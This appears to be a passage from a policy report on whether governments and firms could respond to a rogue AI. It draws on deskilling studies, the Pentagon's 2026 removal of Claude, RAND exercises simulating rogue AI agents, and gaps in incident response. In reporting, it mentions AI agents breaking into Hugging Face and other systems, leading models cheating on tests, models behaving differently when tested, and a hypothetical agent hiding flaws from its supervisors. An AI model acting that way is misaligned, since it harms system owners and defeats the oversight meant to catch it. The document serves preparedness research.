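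These results conflict less than they seem to, because AI users differed in how much thinking they did for themselves. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help. Among high-school students learning mathematics, an unrestricted chatbot lowered later test scores, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that researchers should ask how people use AI instead of whether they have it.

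That conclusion offers employers limited reassurance. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could, as many managers would, and most of the people in the second fractions experiment simply took the answers. The experiments also used chat assistants, so people still had to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply. People supervising an agent that runs a network on its own have fewer occasions to think.

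Programmers who work with recent AI report learning more in some areas and less in others. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills in the process. The engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, but getting better at designing software and directing agents. Neither survey tested what people could do without AI.

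### Watching a system that rarely fails

Supervising an AI agent can be hard even for someone who could do the agent's job. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another until they stop reading them. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, and may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. An administrator at the licensing agency who worked this way could approve a request to open a false account without noticing anything unusual.

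Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position, and part of their evidence on agents is users' own reports. Researchers have studied the problem for much longer in aviation, where computers do much of the flying but pilots must take over if the automation fails. The standard example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of the crash. That analysis links reliance on cockpit automation to pilots understanding less of what the aircraft is doing and responding less well in a crisis.

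It is impossible to tell from a crash how much of the pilots' trouble came from rusty flying skills and how much from surprise. The difference would matter to an agency planning for an AI incident. Inattention mainly delays detection, and people can start paying attention as soon as they know something is wrong. The pilots had minutes to work out what was happening, while the agency's administrators would probably have hours or days. The extra time would help if they were merely confused, but not if they had never learned how the parts of the network work together.

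### The accountants who lost their software

There is much less evidence about whole organisations. *When AI performs, what remains?* calls for studies that follow workplaces over years and examine how they cope when a system fails. The most detailed case so far is an accounting firm in northern Europe that used software much simpler than today's AI. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who call the firm AccComp, first described the case in 2018 and gave a fuller account in 2023.

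AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounting for other companies. This included tracking how much value clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year. In AccComp's country, companies calculate this depreciation under one set of rules for their accounts and another for tax, so accountants have to track the gap between the two figures. If they neglect it for several years, the resulting error is hard to trace. The official guidance is sparse, and accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

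In 2008 the firm bought a program that did nearly all of this automatically. It calculated the depreciation, incorporated changes in the law and produced a report that looked like the official tax form. It could also show how it reached its results, but the accountants rarely used this feature. Managers knew that expertise might fade, so they appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. The managers only encouraged the other accountants to attend, and never tested their knowledge.

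The software worked so well that the tax agency had fewer questions. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but began submitting them unchecked. When the agency asked a question, one accountant, Mary, pasted in the answer that the software suggested. Another, Amy, often stopped listening during internal training because the software took care of the rules.

In 2015, after seven years, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. They did not realise how much the old program had been doing. The new system had no special functions for this work, so the accountants had to return to spreadsheets. The accountant who had attended the outside training disliked the decision and soon left.

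A few months later, the tax agency and some clients asked why the figures did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. Amy said they "kind of didn't even know" that the old program had done this, or that somebody needed to. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures from then on.

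Two of the effects Bainbridge described occurred here. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years and had long experience of the task, but now felt unsure how to do it. Amy and Mary had joined around the time the firm introduced the software and had never fully learned the harder parts of the task. Inattention made both problems worse, because nobody was checking the reports.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with two reinforcing loops. One operates on each accountant:

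1. The task is tedious, so the accountant relies on the software.
2. The software makes no visible mistakes, and the accountant becomes complacent.
3. The accountant pays less attention to the calculations, the rules and the results.
4. Skill fades, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the software more attractive.

The other loop involves management. The software saves time, so the firm performs better and managers see no reason to insist on training. Skills then fade further, and the firm relies on the software even more. This is an example of capability masking. Nothing in either loop would stop it, and at AccComp the decline came to light only when managers removed the software for an unrelated reason.

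AccComp recovered. The accountants studied old client records still stored in the program and used its spreadsheets to work out how it had made its calculations. They read the tax law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. Managers held workshops on practice cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm gave up the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They had begged for the automatic functions back, but managers decided that people should be able to do the work themselves. The firm later tried to automate some repetitive steps again while keeping the expertise in its teams.

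This account is limited because only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, they were describing events from memory, and nobody had measured their skills before 2008. But the researchers went to AccComp to ask about automation in general, not because of a scandal, and found the problem by accident. Few firms would volunteer such a story, so similar cases may be more common than the published record suggests.

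AccComp also had advantages that an agency might lack after an AI incident. The software's maker was willing to help and the records were sound, so the accountants could relearn the job from the system that had replaced them. Administrators could not safely relearn their work from a rogue AI agent.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the lack of skill that remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. The organisation may by then be short of skilled staff and unwritten know-how, and the remaining staff may doubt their own judgement, even though managers may expect people's abilities to return once the system has gone. The idea fits AccComp well, but Frimpong offers little independent support for it. He cites the AccComp research as evidence, and his own example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. He acknowledges that no public account shows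 whether the tool affected the recruiters' judgement.

### How quickly skills fade, and whether judgement lasts

None of these studies shows how fast skill disappears. The Polish doctors may have become less observant within three months, while the Norwegian ones showed no lasting change after using AI for a similar or longer time. AccComp's accountants had lost important knowledge after seven years, but the researchers could not tell when they lost it. These studies therefore don't support Sahoo's assumption that an institution loses 8% or 9% of its capacity a year. Recovery time is a little clearer. Attention may return quickly, but AccComp took about two years to rebuild a fairly narrow skill with plenty of help.

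The evidence on which skills go first is also limited, but it points towards those that people use least often. At AccComp, the accountants struggled with adjustments and exceptions, which the software had handled without their seeing how. Some losses do little harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) contrast the narrow loss of mental arithmetic to calculators with a broad loss across reasoning, writing and judgement. Calculators are reliable and, like the Postal Service's address readers, easy to check, whereas a person whose general judgement had weakened might not notice the loss. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also argue that AI models are not reliable enough to make a broad loss safe. Better models have since weakened that point, but it still applies to a rogue AI, because an agent trying to deceive its supervisors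 is most dangerous when it is highly competent.

People who stop doing a task may also lose the ability to judge it, yet many plans for supervising AI assume they will keep that ability. The accountants at the accounting firm lost the ability to produce the reports and to check them, and outsiders found the errors. In the programming experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind the others in working out why code fails, which is a large part of judging code.

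Judgement may last longer in people who learned the job before automation arrived. Carol, AccComp's head of accounting services, knew the subject well, and when she asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, her staff could not explain them. An organisation can easily test for this kind of loss by asking such questions. Jacob Sherson, a researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". That was true at AccComp because nobody with Carol's knowledge had asked in time.

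The licensing agency's current administrators would therefore probably recognise a badly run network for some years after an agent took over, provided they kept looking at it. The people hired afterwards are a greater worry, because they might pass every review of their work with the agent, and the agency would have no earlier record of their unaided skill for comparison.

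## Whether governments can replace an AI supplier

An agency whose staff have lost some of their skills could still drop a faulty AI system if it had another one to use. The Pentagon had to switch systems in 2026, when it expelled Anthropic. Until then, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic because they disagreed over what the military could use Claude for, not because Claude had malfunctioned. But it still had to find and replace Claude everywhere it relied on it, during a war with Iran.

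### How the Pentagon expelled Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person approving each one. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

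According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

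On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave him three days to accept its terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to keep supplying Claude. The two threats relied on opposite assumptions about whether the military could easily do without Claude.

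After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products "immediately", and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Trump nevertheless gave the military six months to phase Claude out. Within a week there were reports that American forces had used Claude in Iran after the ban (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days, which ran out on 2 September.

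Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

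On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company that can change how its model behaves may be a supply-chain risk whatever its motives, and did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage and deception, and that it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

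The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but civilian agencies can still use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November.

The government had softened its position well before these rulings. Lin found that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract right after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing how to work with the company on a newer model, Mythos. The courts forced some of this change. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a preliminary ruling in late March had already let agencies outside the Pentagon keep using Claude.

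### What took minutes and what took months

Palantir supplies the military with data-analysis software and hosted Claude on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to the company as saying it is "simple to swap out the models". The magazine expected the rest of the switch to be much slower, because staff would have to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately and any replacement would need security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

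| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Installing a different model | Minutes |
| Announcing a deal with another supplier, OpenAI | Hours after the blacklisting |
| Moving about 90% of classified work | 188 days after the removal order |
| Ending all use of Claude | About seven months after the order |
| Finding all the code that Claude helped to write | No reliable method |

The 90% figure is an estimate by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had led the talks with Anthropic. He gave it on 10 September, eight days after the deadline, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that all the work on Palantir's systems, including the Maven intelligence platform, had moved months earlier. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre republished the story as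 *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Michael said that Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT models better. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Both men had an interest in a smooth transition, and neither offered measurements. 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, gives a less positive account. The BBC's sources said the military relied on Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran, and a former defence official said that removing such a deeply integrated tool was bound to be disruptive.

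The difficulty arose partly because Claude also reached the government through other companies' products. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Palantir had built Claude into its platforms, Microsoft into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon into Bedrock, a service that rents out models. An agency could cancel its contract with Anthropic and still have Claude in several of its systems. In July the Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to search for Anthropic products and remove them by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which suggests that the laboratory had not kept a list of them. The appeals court accepted that examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain, and treated this as a reason to allow a complete ban.

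Code written with Claude is even harder to remove. Many programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Goodwin and Salem note that nobody can reliably tell its output from human work afterwards. A developer might vouch for their own program but not for all the components it borrows from elsewhere. This hardly matters in a contract dispute, since the code keeps working without Claude, but it could matter a great deal after an incident with a rogue AI. If the licensing agency's agent had hidden a flaw in the software it repaired, switching to another supplier would leave the flaw in place, and investigators would not know which programs to check first.

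An agency that switches suppliers also loses some of its ability to judge what the AI produces. People who had used Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to relearn, because they had developed their own ways of working around one model's tendencies.

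### Technical dependence or political pressure

The six-month phase-out may be weak evidence of how much the military depended on Claude. A government that really thought Claude was dangerous would hardly have kept it running through a war. Goodwin and Salem take the delay as a sign that the ban came more from "institutional pressure" than from any real security concern, and they see the later softening as further evidence. Lin's findings support their view. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By August the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

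On that reading, the Pentagon took six months because nothing forced it to move faster. If officials had believed that Claude was attacking their networks, they might have cut it off in an afternoon and put up with the disruption. Michael's account fits this, since the Pentagon apparently moved the Maven work well before the deadline.

But the reason for the ban is separate from the difficulty of carrying it out. The Pentagon finished about a month late even though Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, Anthropic had offered to help, and OpenAI was ready to step in almost at once. Political pressure might explain why the Pentagon tolerated Claude for six months, but not why some of the work was still running on Claude after the deadline. Complicated integration is the likelier cause of that delay.

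The Pentagon's limited use of Claude should also have made it fairly easy to replace. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than an agent, running on top of existing software and unable to launch a weapon. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, still did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email. The official got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Such limits frustrate staff but make the model easier to remove. Removing the licensing agency's agent would leave a much bigger gap.

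The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Claude is inside a classified network, Anthropic has no back door into it, cannot see how the military uses it, and cannot technically enforce its own rules. A safety monitor scores requests for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. This protects the military from interference, but it also means that if Claude misbehaved on such a network, Anthropic could not notice or stop it, and the Pentagon's own staff would have to. Anthropic still has influence through new versions of the model. The appeals court said the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber", and only Anthropic can train Claude's replacements.

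### What makes a replacement easier to find

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of which company made it. By September the military was using OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok, which he said suited different missions. A government that already uses several suppliers can suspend one without waiting for another to qualify. That wait could be long, as Anthropic's clearance for secret work took 18 months.

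Hegseth's January AI strategy also calls for the Pentagon to deploy new frontier models (the most capable available) within 30 days of their release. Officials who can approve a model that quickly could use the same procedure to replace one in an emergency. But they would have less time to find a new model's faults before people came to rely on it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some protection that no contract can, because a supplier cannot withdraw a copy that an agency keeps on its own machines. The best of these models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Hugging Face relied on one in July when commercial models refused to help. But an agency would need suitable computers and people to run them.

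Replacing a supplier is also easier if software connects to every model in the same way. When a program only sends a model text and reads the reply, engineers can switch it to a different model with little effort. They still have to test the instructions they wrote for the old model on the new one, and check which files and accounts the new model can reach. A common interface therefore shortens the quick part of the Pentagon's timetable more than the slow part.

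Even if rival models are similar, their makers may not accept the same terms. OpenAI at first agreed to the Pentagon's demands, but after protests from the public and its own employees it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Companies that foresee this choice may avoid military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. The think tank AFPI supported the government in court, and its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Both concerns are weaker if the Pentagon has several suppliers, because a single refusal would then matter less.

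### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

A government with several models to choose from still needs someone to decide which is good enough. In April 2026 GAO published a review of how the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration buy AI. According to Legis1, a political news and data service, officials had trouble getting access to technical experts who could evaluate suppliers' proposals, found the costs hard to understand, and had no widely used contract language to draw on.

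None of the four agencies GAO reviewed had a formal policy requiring officials to record what they learned from buying AI. The General Services Administration was supposed to run an online library of such lessons, but agencies were not contributing to it. GAO's review came out five weeks after the Pentagon began removing Claude. An agency forced to change its own supplier would want to know which connections were hardest to undo and how staff tested the new models, but might find that nobody had written this down.

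These ordinary purchasing problems resemble those that left agencies dependent on IT contractors. They become more serious after an AI failure, when a buyer may have only days to compare a supplier's repaired model with a rival's. The Pentagon could at least rely on users who had spent months with AI tools. Brookings found smaller agencies with only a few AI projects, and these agencies have far fewer experienced users to consult.

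### Working with no model at all

The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, so its experience does not show whether it could have worked without any. After an incident with a rogue AI, officials might have to stop using all models for a while, either because they don't yet know which one was at fault or because several might share the same weakness. In that case a second supplier would not help, and an agency would need a fallback that people could run themselves.

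Many offices could probably cope with losing their AI supplier for now. Claude reached the military less than two years before the ban, so most of the analysts who used it had recently done their jobs without it. By contrast, the accounting firm that struggled after giving up its software had relied on it for seven years. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week, which they could give up for a few days without much harm.

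Staffing cuts may remove this option before fading skills do. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an AI system does, was "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but he would let an agent run alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a careful analysis of the network beforehand.

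Those conditions would limit the damage a rogue agent could do but would not provide anyone to take over its work. Checking an agent usually takes fewer people than doing its job, so a department that cannot spare the checkers is unlikely to have enough staff for the job itself. Rojas was giving his own view at a conference, where Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed. Phogat wanted to keep people in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

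New employees will also have less experience of working without AI. The State Department now teaches new foreign service officers to use it in their initial training. One Pentagon official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The official wanted people to learn a new skill, and they may well do so, but if the rule lasts, some of them will never have produced that work without AI.

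Britain has a further reason to plan for a period without AI, because its government depends on foreign companies. Computer Weekly reported that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, run on American companies' models. Switching to another American supplier would protect the Cabinet Office if a single company failed, but not if the US government restricted access to all of them. It had already used its export-control powers to take a leading model offline that summer. The Cabinet Office has withheld its continuity plans, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff have practised working without these tools.

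## Who could respond to a rogue AI today, and whether AI could fill the gaps

Officials can test whether they would cope with an AI failure by rehearsing one. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND began running exercises in which officials and policy analysts had to advise the US president during a simulated attack by rogue AI agents. The participants concluded that the government lacked much of what they wanted to use.

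### Four rehearsals of a rogue AI attack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, called Robot Insurgency, over two months. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator chaired the meeting. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

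In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories for reasons nobody understood.

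In every run, the players' choices depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that might include China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

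They also wanted a team that could study an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its origin and tell whether it had acted by accident. They were unsure whether the government should employ such a team or borrow one from the AI companies, which have most of the talent.

The players also wanted a targeted shutdown, which would switch off the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but they had no way to carry one out. Officials would have to know which robots and control systems were in use and reach the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. They would also need off switches that still worked after an attacker had taken over the software. The players had no plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down. They had no list of the most vulnerable systems either, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. In one run, players added that the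 agents had probably got into the telecommunications networks, so the government would need another way to give orders.

RAND's breakdown of the players shows how much government experience each group had.

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Other current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
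| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players counted as current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the last run. The exercises therefore show what informed people believed was missing, and some players may not have known what agencies already had. The exercises are also weak evidence about smaller incidents because the scenario was extreme. By the second turn, the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

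Even if the players were right about every gap, they were mostly describing competence that the government had never built, such as a team that could identify a rogue AI model, rather than competence it had lost by relying on AI. The accounting firm that gave up its software could relearn the work from old records, but a government building this ability for the first time has no old manuals or retired experts to consult. The main exception is the manual backups that players wanted for critical infrastructure. People have run many of those systems by hand, and they could lose that skill if AI agents took over.

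### The six response tasks in late 2026

The table shows who is best placed to carry out each response task now, and the main weakness in each case.

| Task | Best placed to do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | The AI company or the victim | No US federal rule makes companies report incidents involving internal models |
| Find its cause | The AI company and investigators it invites | Government evaluators depend largely on what the company shows them |
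| Decide | The company's executives, or whoever runs the affected network | No agreed threshold for an emergency |
| Contain it | The company for models on its own servers, and network operators for their own systems | The company cannot switch off copies that run elsewhere |
| Keep working without it | Whoever runs the affected service | Few outsiders can tell whether the fallback works |
| Repair or replace it | The AI company | The buyer may be unable to judge the repair |

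In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues found that detection relied on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

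Other incidents may never have become public. CNAS quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. A company faces strong pressure to disclose an incident that harms somebody else, but it can keep quiet about one that stays within its own network.

US law does little to change this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, write that California, Illinois and New York have reporting laws, but that the July incident was probably not serious enough to trigger them. Even when these laws apply, companies have to send little more than a summary. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the US framework for testing new models had no public standard for such reports. American officials therefore had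 to ask for information after the July incident. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

### The American and British AI institutes

The US government would turn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to find the cause of a failure. CAISSI is a small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models and has $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has about $88 million, long-term funding commitments, and priority access to more than $2 billion of national computing resources. In July 2026 the institute published tests in which every leading model cheated or tried to.

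Nobody has led CAISSI for long in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported his departure on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The head of CAISSI's parent organisation, the standards agency NIST, has filled in since then.

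In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described plans to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. One White House official complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials said that by November, CAISSI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. This could give them more influence and perhaps more money, but critics fear it could also let politicians alter or suppress their findings. Outsiders cannot easily check whether that happens, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

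CAISSI also buys in some of its expertise. In October it and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions that tests how AI models handle chemistry knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, says that Scale knew how to build tests, while the government knew more about the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. A smart buyer should work this way, provided its staff can judge the test they receive. But the partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first test, whereas a team responding to an incident might need a new test within days.

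Planning has moved slowly too. In July 2025, the government's AI Action Plan called for federal agencies to prepare for AI incidents. Ten months later, two officials working on this gave a presentation titled *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after the presentation.

### Who can order a shutdown

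Even a written threshold for declaring an emergency may not ensure a response. After the July incident, Fortune (2026) quoted AI safety experts who thought OpenAI's models might have crossed a line at which the company's own policy required it to pause development. In late August OpenAI was still pausing some work on its models, but this was its own decision, and under the policy nobody outside the company could have required a pause.

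The US cybersecurity agency CISA has clearer powers over a small part of the problem. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, explains that CISA can order civilian federal agencies to deal with a threat within hours or days. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a dangerous flaw. CISA could use the same power to make a federal agency disconnect a rogue AI agent. It has no such power over the military's operational systems, or over a private bank that uses the same agent.

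The president has broader emergency powers, but they are not well suited to dealing with a rogue AI. According to Egan and colleagues, the law presidents have used most often covers only threats that arise wholly or substantially outside the country. It seems unlikely to cover a model that an American company built and ran in the United States.

In October 2026 President Trump appointed four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its task is to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that it may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Officials might persuade these companies to act quickly in a crisis, since all six have promised to cooperate.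 But as of early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that any of these powers would work for long. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) calls kill switches, pauses and restrictions on access "all futile", because most apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on a company's off switch, but it applies less well to the July incident, in which the agents depended on models that OpenAI was running. A company can still stop a model that it hosts, so an off switch remains useful.

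CISA practised parts of the response to AI incidents in two exercises in 2024. The first included the FBI, allied governments, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The exercises led to a guide on how companies and agencies should share information. The guide would help people find the right person to call, but it would not help them tell whether a utility's staff can run the water system by hand.

### Whether the companies are keeping their own skills

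The AI companies are involved in most of the response tasks, so everyone else's plans depend on their competence. AI now writes most of their code, though at Google DeepMind about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure suggests that engineers are still paying attention, but it does not show whether they could find faults without AI, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers.

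These companies also have advantages that the accounting firm lacked. They can hire almost anyone they want, and many of their engineers learned to program before AI could do it for them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes OpenAI's slow response in July to weak monitoring and governance. As AI does more of the work, lost skill could become a more important cause of slow responses.

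Outside experts inside the companies could make up for some of this. OpenAI had outside help with its investigation of the July incident. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) names the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. These outsiders joined after the damage. Two agreements from autumn 2026 put evaluators in place beforehand:

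- Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.
- OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

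Embedded evaluators could save time after an incident. At Macondo, government scientists lost time working out what to ask BP for. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems could start asking useful questions on the first day. Evaluators might also hear about an early warning, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI, that had not reached the company's leaders.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but METR can only report what it finds, while the examiners' regulator can order a bank to change what it does. The arrangement also depends on the company's consent, and a handful of evaluators could not run a large investigation. METR now works inside both companies, so it could notice a problem they share, but it would have to divide its experts if both had an emergency in the same week.

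### What AI can already do for responders

A government without enough experts might use AI in their place. The best example so far is Hugging Face's response to the July attack. An AI system that sorts security alerts first flagged the attack. Other AI agents then reconstructed the timeline, found which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

Even with the AI, people still needed to be available. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also recommends that other organisations choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before they need it.

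Governments face the same problem of access. Covino and colleagues recommend a federal strategy to give agencies and infrastructure operators access to the best cyber-capable models. The Decoder reported that an executive order had already directed agencies to expand their use of AI-powered defences. A June 2026 memorandum went further, promising national security staff the most capable models "without delay". *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) contrasts this promise with the experience of Hugging Face, which had to fall back on a Chinese model.

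AI has also become good at investigation in general. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. This measure of AI's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

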